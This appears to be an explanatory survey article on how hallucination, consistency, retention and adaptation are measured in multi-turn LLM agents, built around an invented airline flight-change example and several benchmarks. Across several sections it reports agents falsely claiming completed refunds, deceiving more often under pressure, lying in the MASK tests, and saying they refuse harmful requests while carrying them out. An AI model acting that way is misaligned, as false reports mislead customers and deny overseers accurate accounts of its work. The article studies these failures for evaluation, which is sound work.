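# Measuring hallucination, consistency, retention and adaptation in LLM agents over many turns

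## What is being measured when an agent works over many turns?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses software tools to work through a task. The model reads the task, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it finishes or gives up. Such agents answer customers, write code and operate websites. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, divide this loop into reasoning, acting, observing and remembering, and stress that a mistake at one stage can spread to later steps.

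Evaluators used to test a language model mostly by asking one question and marking one answer. An agent may send a dozen messages and tool requests before it gives a final result, and it can make many mistakes along the way even if that result is correct. Hallucination measures count what the agent makes up. Consistency measures compare its behaviour across repeated attempts, or its later statements with its earlier ones. Retention measures check whether the agent still uses what it learned earlier in the task, and adaptation measures check whether it changes its approach when the first one fails.

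### A flight change in six turns

In an invented example, a customer has a ticket from Denver to Boston on Friday and wants to fly on Sunday instead. In the first turn, she explains this and says she must land before 6 p.m., and the agent asks for her booking code. In the second, she gives the code, and the agent looks up the booking and tells her it is a non-refundable economy ticket. In the third, she asks for options. The agent searches Sunday's flights, finds one that lands at 3:40 p.m. for $60 more and one that lands at 8:15 p.m. for no extra fare, and offers her the earlier flight.

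In the fourth turn she asks about fees. The agent has the airline's written policy in its instructions, and answers that a change costs $40, which brings the total to $100. In the fifth she accepts. The agent tries to make the change and gets an error, because it used a card number that is not in her profile. It looks up the profile, finds the right card and makes the change. In the sixth she asks for her new arrival time and the agent gives it.

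A turn is one exchange between the agent and a user or environment, consisting of a message or action and the reply to it. A step is a smaller unit, made up of the agent's reasoning, the action it takes and the result it sees. The fifth turn above contains four steps (a failed change, a profile lookup, a successful change and a message to the customer), and the whole conversation contains eleven. Five of the eleven steps are tool calls, which are requests that the model writes in a fixed format for other software to carry out. The scaffold is the program that passes these requests along, returns the results and keeps the loop going. A run is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the full record of the run's steps in order.

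Terminology varies between sources. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a scaffold a "harness". It also points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together. The word "turn" needs care too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) counts every read, write and message as a turn. By that count, OpenAI's GPT-5 needed an average of 23.9 turns for a retail task, and the customer spoke in only about five of them.

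An airline would not want to try out an untested agent on real customers, so a second language model, called the simulated user, usually plays the customer. This arrangement became common with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests. Its airline part has 50 tasks and a made-up database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. For each task, the simulated user gets a short description of the customer and what the customer wants. The agent never sees this description. The researchers refined each description until only one final state of the database could be correct, so that a program could grade the result. Some things are hard for a program to check, such as whether the agent described the airline's policy correctly, so evaluators often give the trajectory and a set of written criteria to another language model, the LLM judge.

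### What the success score leaves out

In *τ-bench* the score for a run is the product of two checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, which a program checks by searching for the exact text. If the flight task requires a booking on the 3:40 p.m. flight and a message that contains "3:40", the run described above scores 1.

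The run still scores 1 if the agent makes up a fact. In the fourth turn, for example, it might tell the customer that changes are free if she makes them two days ahead, though the policy contains no such rule. The booking still goes through, $100 is taken from her card, and the score doesn't change. The run also scores 1 if the agent contradicts itself, telling her in the second turn that the ticket is non-refundable and in the sixth that she can cancel for a full refund. The same is true if the agent repeats a failed plan, sending the same wrong card number four times before looking up her profile.

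A forgotten detail can do more harm. If the agent forgets the 6 p.m. limit and books the 8:15 flight, the run scores 0. Finally, the evaluator may rerun the same task from the beginning and get a different outcome. On this second run, the agent encounters the card error and transfers the customer to a human colleague without changing anything. This run also scores 0, although the first customer now has the wrong ticket and the second has only lost some time.

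Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a score of 1 might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good run, since an agent could, for instance, issue a return that the customer had never confirmed. To estimate how much this gap matters, Cao and colleagues later ran three models on *τ-bench* and had an LLM judge check each successful run for six kinds of violation, including invented policy, invented data and claims about actions that the agent had not taken. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one violation. Counting those runs as failures lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate on the retail tasks from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed the order of the two models. These are 2025 models, and the exact figures depend on the judge, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes themselves and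 agreed with the judge on about 94% of them.

More recent models show a similar gap in a different setting. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, recorded 3,718 runs by eleven models operating real Android phones. In 51.24% of the successful runs, the agent at some point strayed from every workable path or went round in a loop. A few wasted taps may be harmless, so this is less serious than inventing a refund rule. But the model with the highest success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lowest on recovering after it had strayed, a weakness that its success rate doesn't show. Averages like those in *τ-bench* can also hide how much luck was involved. In one condition of *DetourBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 had a success rate of 38% on single runs, but only 8% when the test required three successes out of three.

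Failed runs also differ from one another, although they all score 0. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted the failed runs of eight model families on the successor to *τ-bench*. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent's last message claimed that the job was done. One such agent announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of. In another 38%, the agent admitted that it could not do the task or passed it on, and the remaining 17% were unclear. Occasionally a 0 is unfair to the agent. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

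### Hallucination, error and lying

Most people would call the free-change rule in the fourth turn a hallucination, but researchers have used that word in at least two senses. In early work on translation and summarising, it meant text that departed from the source document. Once people started asking language models questions without supplying a document, it also came to mean false statements about the world in general.

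*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction clearly. An *intrinsic* hallucination conflicts with the context, which is the text the model has in front of it. An *extrinsic* hallucination conflicts with the model's training data, and the context neither supports nor refutes it. In one example, a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A model hallucinates extrinsically if it describes the unusual novels on sale at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

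The first kind matters most for the flight agent. The facts it needs (the fare, the fee, the card on file) are in its instructions or come back from a tool, and a checker can compare them with what the agent tells the customer. A statement with this kind of checkable support is grounded. The second kind is harder to test because outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HALLUHARD* that a model may have learned a different claim from another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data. They ask the model to cite its sources, and they check those sources.

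Many mistakes are not hallucinations. An agent might read both Sunday flights correctly and then pick a bad one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call this a planning error because the agent understood the situation but chose badly. Agents can also act on things they have made up, such as a button that is not on the page, which makes planning errors harder to separate from hallucinations. Arithmetic is a borderline case. If the agent adds $40 and $60 and gets $110, Fan and colleagues would call it a reasoning error and leave it out, but Cao and colleagues count wrong refund sums as failures to report data faithfully, alongside invented flight details.

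When an agent says "I don't know what the fee is", researchers call this abstention, and by most definitions it is not a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word hallucination for wrong answers given without expressing doubt, because a hedged answer at least warns the reader to check it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as stating something other than what one believes, with the intention that someone else will believe it. To find out what a model "believes", they asked it about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the same fact into a situation that gave the model a reason to misstate it, and compared the two answers. Among the models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok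 2. However, they built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately.

The evidence can be somewhat better with agents, because the trajectory records what the agent had been told. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases such as an agent reporting a successful download right after a tool has returned the message that the file does not exist. Each task had a neutral version and one that added pressure or temptation, with the same facts and tool results in both. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception rose from 2.2% in the neutral version to 36.8% in the other. Misreading alone can hardly explain the increase, since the agent had the same tool results to read. A single false report is harder to interpret, because the same false sentence can come from a gap in knowledge, a habit of agreeing with the user or the pursuit of a goal,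 and the sentence alone is not enough to tell which, as *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the flight agent announces a refund that never happened, an evaluator can establish from the database that the claim is ungrounded, but needs further evidence to call it a lie.

### Three choices behind every number

Any rate of this kind depends on what is counted, what the count is divided by, and who or what decides each case. If the agent in the six-turn conversation makes 20 checkable statements and two are false (the free change in the fourth turn and the full refund in the sixth), there are hallucinations in 10% of statements (2 of 20), 33% of replies (2 of 6) and 100% of runs (1 of 1). If the LLM judge is given the conversation but not the airline's policy, it can detect the false refund claim, which contradicts the second turn, but not the invented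 free-change rule. The measured rate by statement then drops to 5%, even though the agent's replies are the same.

Published measures differ in just these ways.

| Measure | What is counted | Divided by | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Yao and colleagues | Runs with the right final database and the required information | All runs | A program |
| Hallucination rate, Fan and colleagues | Claims whose cited source is missing or does not support them | Claims that the judge could extract and verify | An LLM judge with web search |
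| Corrupt success, Cao and colleagues | Successful runs with at least one violation | Successful runs | An LLM judge with the policy and the full record |
| False success, Advani | Failed runs whose last message claims completion | Failed runs | The benchmark's score for the failure, a search for set phrases for the claim |
| Deception rate, Xu and colleagues | Runs that misrepresent the known facts | All runs in the same condition | An LLM judge |

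The denominator is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. Advani's 45% is the share of failed airline runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. Only 393 of the 1,797 airline runs failed, so these false claims occurred in about 10% of all runs. Fan and colleagues change the unit within one benchmark, counting single claims for law, medicine and research questions, and whole responses for code.

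Evaluators have to make the same decisions for the other properties. To score retention on the flight task, an evaluator could ask the agent in the sixth turn what time limit the customer gave, or check whether the flight it booked meets that limit. An agent might well pass the first test and fail the second. For consistency, two runs that end in the same booking agree if the unit is the outcome, but may disagree if the unit is the sequence of tool calls. For adaptation, the evaluator has to decide how many tries with the same wrong card number count as a repeated plan, since a second try is often sensible after a network fault.

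The field has no agreed standard for any of this. Kim and colleagues reviewed the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an earlier survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that also found no consistent use of the term.

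Liu and colleagues do not expect everyone to adopt a single definition of hallucination. They want each benchmark to specify what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. This would make results easier to compare but would not resolve the disagreements. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might confidently answer today that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. Bang and colleagues would classify this as an outdated fact rather than a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. It is a hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition, and also under Liu and colleagues' if the benchmark uses the real world as its reference.

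## When does an agent's action count as hallucinated?

A click or a tool call can't be true or false the way a sentence can, so counting hallucinated actions requires a different test. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a single action with the information the agent had at that moment. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks the final answer and, if it is wrong, labels the whole run hallucinated and searches backwards for the step that caused the error. The same run can count as hallucinated under one test but not the other.

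### A password sent to the wrong person

Zhang and colleagues divide the information available to an agent into its instructions, the history of what it has done and seen, and its current observation, such as the open web page. An action counts as hallucinated if it conflicts with any of these. An agent that clicks a button missing from the page is unfaithful to its observation. One that redoes a finished step is unfaithful to its history, and one that acts on a wish the user never expressed is unfaithful to its instructions.

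Their main example takes place in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where an agent does office work and exchanges messages with colleagues played by language models. The agent has to tell several colleagues that their passwords are invalid. It writes to Mike Chen and then tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but it adds Mark's name to a click command that takes only a button number, and the page doesn't change. Although the next observation still shows the chat with Mike, the agent assumes it has reached Mark and sends Mark's password to Mike.

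The agent makes two mistakes here, a bad click and then the message, but only the message is a hallucination by this definition. Zhang and colleagues attribute the click to poor knowledge of web interfaces, so they call it wrong but not hallucinated. The message counts as hallucinated because the agent writes it while the page in front of it shows the wrong name. The definition also excludes mistakes that arise because the history is too long for the model to read in full.

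The definition attributes hallucinated actions to information that the agent has made up or misread, but it also covers actions that "overstep domain constraints". An agent that reads the airline's refund rule correctly and breaks it anyway has overstepped a constraint without making up or misreading anything, so it is unclear whether its action counts as hallucinated.

Repeated actions raise a similar problem. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) use the term "operational hallucination" for an agent that keeps sending the same tool call, sometimes until it is stuck in a loop on a legitimate task. They take this as a sign that the agent has misjudged the state of its environment. That may often be right, but an agent can also read an error message correctly and repeat the call because it fails to find an alternative. That is a failure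 to adapt, and calling it a hallucination adds little.

### Freezing the agent before it acts

Agents rarely take the same path twice, which makes it hard to catch a hallucination and harder to compare two models. Zhang and colleagues address this by testing models on snapshots of single steps. They ran agents on tasks from six existing test environments, edited where necessary to make a risky situation likely, and read the resulting trajectories by hand. They discarded failures with other causes, such as an unfamiliar interface or a CAPTCHA. In the remaining trajectories, they looked for a step at which the risk was present and the agent had enough information to respond properly, and saved everything the model would see at that step. Each model under test receives the snapshot and writes one action, so every model faces the same situation and the test needs no live website or database.

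Finding these steps by hand is slow, so the researchers also produced variants automatically. To simulate a failed switch between chats, they took a trajectory in which the agent had moved from one colleague's chat to another's and replaced the new page with the previous one, as if the click had done nothing. To simulate an unexpected question from a colleague, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write three questions and insert each into the same page.

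The same o4-mini model then acts as the judge. It reads the agent's reasoning and action and scores them 2 (faithful), 1 (incomplete) or 0 (hallucinated). In the example of the failed chat switch, the agent gets 2 if it notices that its click had no effect and adjusts. It gets 1 if it does something sensible, such as clicking again, without showing that it has noticed. It gets 0 if it carries on as though the new chat were open.

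The middle score, 1, partly reflects a limit of the method. In another case from TheAgentCompany, an agent asks the chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline, and she asks how long they will be unavailable, which nobody has told the agent. In the original run, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "1-2 weeks", which would earn a 0. An agent that admits it doesn't know gets 2. One that searches for the answer gets 1, because the snapshot allows only one action and the evaluator can't see whether the search would have led to an honest reply.

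With C as the set of snapshots and |C| as their number, the benchmark has two scores:

utility score = (1 / |C|) × sum of Utility(c) over all snapshots c

hallucination rate = (number of snapshots with Utility(c) = 0) / |C|

The utility in the formula is presumably half the judge's mark. The judge's marks run up to 2, but the reported utility scores never exceed 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.000 on pop-ups, where a perfect record on the judge's scale would give 2. Marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 fit all the published results, whereas unhalved marks would make some of them impossible. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has an overall hallucination rate of 0.416, so at least 58.4% of its marks were 1 or 2. Unhalved, its marks would average at least 0.584, but its reported utility is 0.488.

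On that assumption, the two published scores also reveal how often each mark occurred:

share faithful = 2 × utility score − (1 − hallucination rate)

share incomplete = 2 × (1 − hallucination rate − utility score)

For Qwen2.5-7B this gives about 39% faithful, 19% incomplete and 42% hallucinated.

### Results by type of risk

Zhang and colleagues define six risk settings and split one of them, the flawed history, in two. The table gives hallucination rates for three of the thirteen models they tested, all from 2024 or early 2025.

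| Risk setting | What the agent faces | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something the agent has no way of knowing | 32.3% | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| Unexpected transition | An action has not had the expected effect | 38.5% | 20.5% | 55.1% |
| Unachievable goal | The task requires something that does not exist | 59.3% | 45.7% | 55.7% |
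| Ill-specified instructions | The instructions turn out to be vague, incomplete or misleading | 34.8% | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| Flawed history, repetitive | The agent has been repeating itself | 34.5% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| Flawed history, erroneous | The environment has reported an error | 31.1% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
| Pop-up | An advertisement or notice appears | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| All snapshots | | 33.9% | 29.0% | 41.6% |

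Most models struggled most with impossible goals. In one task, the user wants a list of incidents sorted by a column called "Company eye", a name generated at random for the original test. The page lists every available column, and "Company eye" isn't there. GPT-4o picked "Company" and continued, although it had a command for reporting that a task was infeasible. A customer-service agent that did the same might book a similar flight when the one requested doesn't exist.

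Pop-ups hardly distracted the models, but this may depend on the format in which an agent receives the page. These models received an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements, with the pop-up added at the end. Earlier researchers had given agents screenshots, in which a pop-up can cover what the agent needs, and found that the agents were easily distracted. The weaker models may have done well only because they overlooked the extra text.

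An agent can also hallucinate rarely but make little progress, so the hallucination rate alone can mislead. On ill-specified instructions, DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated in only 5.3% of snapshots, against 33.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, but their utility scores were nearly identical, at 0.518 and 0.514. If incomplete responses earn half marks, DeepSeek's model responded faithfully in about 9% of cases and incompletely in about 86%, while Qwen's responded faithfully in about 36%. DeepSeek's results cover only part of the set because some snapshots were too long for the model.

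The figures in the table come from deterministic runs, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. When the researchers allowed some randomness and repeated the test three times, GPT-4o's rate on repetitive histories fell from 34.5% to an average of 23.3%. They report an overall rate of 41.5% for GPT-4o in this second test, which is hard to reconcile with its rates in the seven individual settings, only one of which is above 38%. The individual rates are probably safer to use.

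### Why these are not everyday rates

Zhang and colleagues chose their snapshots because something had gone wrong or was about to, and an agent may go through a whole run without reaching such a point. GPT-4o's 33.9% therefore does not mean that a third of all its actions are hallucinated.

Estimating an everyday rate also requires knowing how often the risky situations occur and how often the agent hallucinates outside them. Suppose that 2% of an agent's steps are risky, and that it hallucinates in 34% of those and 0.2% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.02 × 0.34 + 0.98 × 0.002, or about 0.9% of steps. If steps were independent, about 23% of 30-step runs would contain at least one hallucinated action. The 2% and the 0.2% are invented, and the snapshots can't provide real values for either.

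The results are also hard to carry over to real use because the model under test inherits a history that another agent produced. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, generated the trajectories for the chat tasks. A better model might never have clicked the wrong thing, and a worse one might make such mistakes far more often. Snapshots are good for comparing how models respond after a mistake, but they can't show which model would send fewer passwords to the wrong people over a month of office work.

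### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

Liu and colleagues worked with complete runs. If y(τ) is the answer that a run τ produces and y_true is the correct answer, the run counts as hallucinated when

y(τ) ≠ y_true

To find the responsible step, one imagines replacing step t with a correct version and letting the agent continue from there, which produces a new run, τ(t). The set H(τ) contains every step whose correction would have led to the right answer:

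H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y_true and y(τ(t)) = y_true }

responsible step = the smallest t in H(τ)

In one example, an agent matches the labels X, Y and Z to the wrong regions in its first step. It then passes the wrong match to a Python program, which computes a wrong answer. Correcting either the original match or the program's input would fix the answer, but the match comes first, so step 1 is responsible.

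This rule gives a different verdict on the misdirected password than *MIRAGE-Bench* does. If the agent had clicked correctly, it would have reached Mark's chat and sent him his own password. The responsible step is therefore the bad click, which Zhang and colleagues consider an ordinary mistake.

The dataset contains 693 runs from seven scaffolds, most of them using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use, and runs average 7.6 steps. Of these runs, 443 count as hallucinated. Liu and colleagues sort them into five categories by what the agent was doing when it went wrong, much as the survey by Lin and colleagues sorts hallucinations by the stage of the agent's loop. They then asked thirteen language models to find the responsible step. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy of the five proprietary models,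 which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Category | Example of what it covers | Runs | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Subgoals that do not fit the task | 67 | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | A summary that misrepresents a source | 82 | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | A wrong calculation or inference | 118 | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | Wrong information that came from the user | 73 | 47.9% |
| Tool use | A missing tool call or a wrong argument | 103 | 11.6% |

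The formula describes an experiment with repaired runs, but people assigned the labels by reading the runs. Ten annotators with graduate-level training in AI received worked solutions and suggested labels from language models, then traced each error back to the step that introduced it. Before discussion, they agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, which is unsurprising because they had the correct answers to compare with. They agreed on the category in 81.9% of cases and on the responsible step in 77.9%, but agreement on the step was only 69.2% for everyday assistance tasks. They resolved disagreements by discussion.

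Some of this disagreement may come from the rule. The formula assumes that a repaired run has a single outcome, but an agent that continues from a corrected step may make the next mistake on one attempt and avoid it on another. If the original run contained two separate mistakes, whether the first belongs in H(τ) could depend on chance.

When the models read a complete run in one pass, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 32.7%, but this rose to 42.7% when it saw the run one step at a time and had to stop at the first hallucination it noticed. Reading step by step used more than three times as many input tokens. These scores measure how well a model finds another agent's mistake, not how often the model hallucinates when it is the agent.

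Tool use was by far the hardest category. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model here, found only 19.4% of the responsible steps, and GPT-5 found 4.9%, below the 7.2% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to track the environment's state as tools change it. Omissions may be another reason, because when an agent fails to call a tool it should have called, the record contains no faulty call for the judge to notice.

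Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of eleven or more, and the average for the three models compared fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. Part of the fall is expected, because a longer run has more wrong steps to choose from.

All these percentages apply to difficult cases. Before annotation, the researchers had four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge every run, and they dropped the runs on which all four agreed. They also dropped runs that had only one or two steps or ended without an answer. So 41.1% probably understates how well Gemini would do on an ordinary set of runs. The share of hallucinated runs in the dataset (443 of 693, or 64%) also reflects this selection, so it is not an estimate of how often agents fail.

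### Where the two tests disagree

The earlier flight agent example shows how much the definitions differ. In the table, "wrong" means that the customer did not get what she should have.

| What the flight agent does | Test of Zhang and colleagues | Test of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a made-up card number, gets an error, finds the real card and books the right flight | The call with the made-up number is hallucinated | The run is not hallucinated |
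| Reads the fares correctly but adds $40 and $60 to get $110, and the final quote is wrong | An ordinary mistake | The run is hallucinated, and the sum is the responsible step |
| Books Monday because the customer typed "Monday" when she meant "Sunday" | No hallucination | The run is hallucinated, under "human interaction" |

The last two rows show a weakness in the backwards search. It can find the cause of a failure, but many failures have causes that involve nothing made up. An agent that believes its user, or repeats a false statement from a web page, is faithful to the information it has. Liu and colleagues count both as hallucinations if the final answer is wrong. That is too broad for a measure of hallucination, though putting all these causes in one list may be sensible for an engineer who wants to repair the agent.

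It is also too narrow, because it ignores everything that happens in a run with a right answer. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at how much this leaves out by testing 18 combinations of models and scaffolds on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. An LLM judge checked the whole trajectory, not just the answer, for 27 kinds of error in two groups. Substantive errors concern the law or the facts of the case, such as citing Article 1300 of a Civil Code that has only 1,260 articles. Agent errors concern how the agent worked, such as contradicting itself or misreading what a tool returned.

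On the questions with a definite right answer, Zhou and colleagues calculated what they call the right-answer-wrong-reason rate:

rate = (runs with a right answer and at least one error) / (runs with a right answer)

On average, 68% of correct answers came from runs with a substantive error, meaning the agent got some point of law or fact wrong along the way, and 37% came from runs with an agent error. The substantive rate varied little, from 61% to 78%. The agent error rate ranged from 7% to 85% and depended heavily on both model and scaffold. With a legal research scaffold called LawThinker, it was 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 85% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

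All these runs would have passed a test based on the final answer. But the 68% doesn't measure how often the agents made things up, because the substantive errors include missing an exception to a rule, giving the wrong deadline and overlooking a relevant fact, and a human law student could do all of these without inventing anything. A single error of any of the 19 substantive kinds is enough to mark the run.

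Zhou and colleagues therefore also report hallucination density, the share of applicable error types that a run contains. Of all the combinations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple reasoning-and-acting loop had the lowest overall rate of runs with an error, at 89.0%. Its substantive density was 0.279, so its average run contained about 28% of the applicable types of substantive error.

The rate could be much lower than 68% on routine legal questions. For the part of the test with definite answers, the researchers kept only questions that six older or smaller models had failed on all four attempts. On questions this hard, more of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, which are likely to have bad reasoning behind them.

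Comparing an action only with the agent's own information comes closer to what people usually mean by a hallucination. But someone has to decide, for every action, what information the agent had and whether it read that information correctly. The final answer is much easier to check, which is probably why evaluators keep returning to it.

### Invented tools and arguments

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, the values that the agent fills in, such as a booking code or a date. A program can detect a call to a nonexistent tool by comparing the name with the list of available tools. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case in code, where a programming agent tried to force a bug fix by importing a software package that did not exist.

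Arguments are harder to check because an invented value can look normal. The flight agent's made-up card number has the right number of digits, and the only sign of a problem is that it appears nowhere in the conversation, the instructions or the tool results. A checker has to trace each value to a source and allow for values that the agent has worked out. If the customer says "Sunday" and the agent enters the date of the coming Sunday, the date is grounded even though she never typed it. If the agent uses a real but expired card from her profile, the argument is wrong but not invented.

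Sometimes an action's argument is almost right. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that click on element 339 when the label is actually a339, perhaps because most other labels on the page are plain numbers. They left such errors out of the benchmark because other models handle the same page easily and it is hard to tell what caused the mistake. We can therefore learn little from their rates about small copying errors, which may well be more common in practice than clicks on a button that doesn't exist.

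The published categories for tool use mix invention with other kinds of error. Of the 103 tool-use runs in *AgentHallu*, 36 involve a wrong argument, 32 a missing call, 23 an irrelevant or incorrect tool, and 12 parallel tool calls that interfered with one another. A missing call, for example, is an omission. Anyone estimating how often agents make up arguments can use at most the 36 wrong-argument runs as a starting point.

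Zhou and colleagues use an even wider class, which also includes calling tools in the wrong order or more often than necessary, but they separate errors in calling a tool from errors in reading its output. Sending the wrong article number to a legal database is a tool-call error. If the database returns a case from 2018 and the agent takes it to be from 2008, they call it observation misuse, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues mean by being unfaithful to an observation. Zhou and colleagues also give their judge the same tool descriptions as the agent. Without these, the judge could not distinguish an invented argument from an unusual one that the tool accepts.

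### False reports of finished work

An agent can also make up past actions. The flight agent might write "I have issued the refund" without having called the refund tool. The scaffold can log each tool call and its result, so an evaluator can check this claim against the log. For most other statements, the evaluator first has to find a suitable source.

Cao and colleagues built this check into their review of successful runs. They sort an agent's actions into reading (looking up a booking), writing (changing it) and communicating (telling the customer about it). A run has what they call execution consistency if its statements about actions match the reads and writes in the log:

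I_ec = 1 if every claim about an action matches the log, and 0 otherwise

The score applies to the whole run, so one false report among ten true ones makes it 0. A separate score measures data faithfulness. If the agent issues a $90 refund and the tool confirms that amount, but the agent tells the customer it was $100, it has misreported data. If it announces the $90 refund without issuing it, it has misreported an action.

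The full formula connects claims and actions with a double-headed arrow. Read strictly, it requires the agent to report everything it does as well as do everything it claims, so a silent change to the booking would fail the test. The explanation in words covers only actions that the agent claims but did not carry out. An evaluator using the measure has to choose between the two readings, and customers would have good reason to care about both kinds of mismatch.

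To compare an agent's claim with the log, a checker needs the time, arguments and result of the relevant call. Suppose that in step 9 the agent writes "I have issued a refund of $100". If the log contains no refund call, the claim is false. It is also false if the agent made a call in step 8 that returned an error or refunded only $60. If the call comes in step 10, the claim was false when the customer read it and became true a moment later. A checker that just looks for a refund call somewhere in the run would catch only the first of these cases.

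A faulty tool can report success even when the action failed, so a careful evaluator also checks the final database. Advani used the database to determine that the $686 refund in the earlier example had not happened.

Identifying an agent's claims is also difficult. "I have issued the refund" is a clear claim, but "You're all set" might refer to the refund, the new booking or nothing in particular. "I'll refund that for you" is a promise, which becomes false only if the agent never keeps it. Cao and colleagues use an LLM judge, GPT-5, to make these decisions. They give it the airline's policy, the task's correct solution and the complete transcript, and it must identify the turn in which a violation occurred.

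An airline that wants to estimate what share of customers its agent misleads should divide the number of runs with a false report by the total number of runs. The test runs also have to resemble its real conversations.

The two definitions of a hallucinated action treat false reports differently. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent's false message to the customer is a hallucinated action because it conflicts with the history. Liu and colleagues' rule instead identifies the missing refund call, because it is limited to steps whose correction would fix the result. Replacing the false message with an honest one ("I have not issued the refund yet") would not put the money in the customer's account. The rule can identify why the refund is missing, but it does not account for the agent's false claim to the customer.

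Yu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which agents refused a harmful request in words but then gathered information for it and carried it out. They measure the gap between what an agent declares and what it does, and propose a supervising program that compares the two while the agent is running and stops it when they conflict. In a simulation on recorded failures, the program caught the observed violations without interrupting the harmless cases, but they have not yet shown how well it works on live agents.

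## How are made-up claims counted in a conversation?

An evaluator can check a reported refund against the log, but most of what an agent tells a user has no log entry, and one long answer can contain a dozen claims. To count the made-up ones, an evaluator has to split the text into claims, find a source for each and decide whether the source supports it. Fan and colleagues did this for three-turn conversations in *HALLUHARD*, and they published the instructions they gave their LLM judge, so readers can follow the count from start to finish.

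### From a seed question to a verdict

The benchmark starts from 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an existing verified set, and a language model wrote another 50 in the style of California bar exams. The research questions are based on papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, so the set includes papers that are probably discussed often in a model's training data and others that hardly appear there.

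The model under test answers the seed question. A simulated user then reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, and does this again after the second answer, for a total of three turns. Every question in the three non-programming domains comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, so the checker has a specific document to look for.

A language model then picks out the claims that can be checked individually. It includes only claims that the answer attributes to a source, and it skips expressions of doubt. The evaluators draw five of these claims at random from each answer. For each claim, another model writes up to five rounds of search queries, and a program downloads the most promising web pages and PDFs in full. The program keeps the passages closest to the claim, about 1,500 words in total, and passes them to the judge.

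The judge checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. If the judge can't decide, a model that can search the web itself takes over.

Both tests are strict. A citation fails the first if its year or page number is wrong, and a claim with three parts fails the second if the source supports only two of them. In one case the judge rejected a citation of a real 1992 physics article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645.

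The hallucination rate by claim is

H = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge could extract and verify

If two of an answer's five sampled claims fail, its failure rate is 40%. If one of the other three has a source that the checker can't open, that claim drops out of the denominator and the rate becomes 2 of 4, or 50%.

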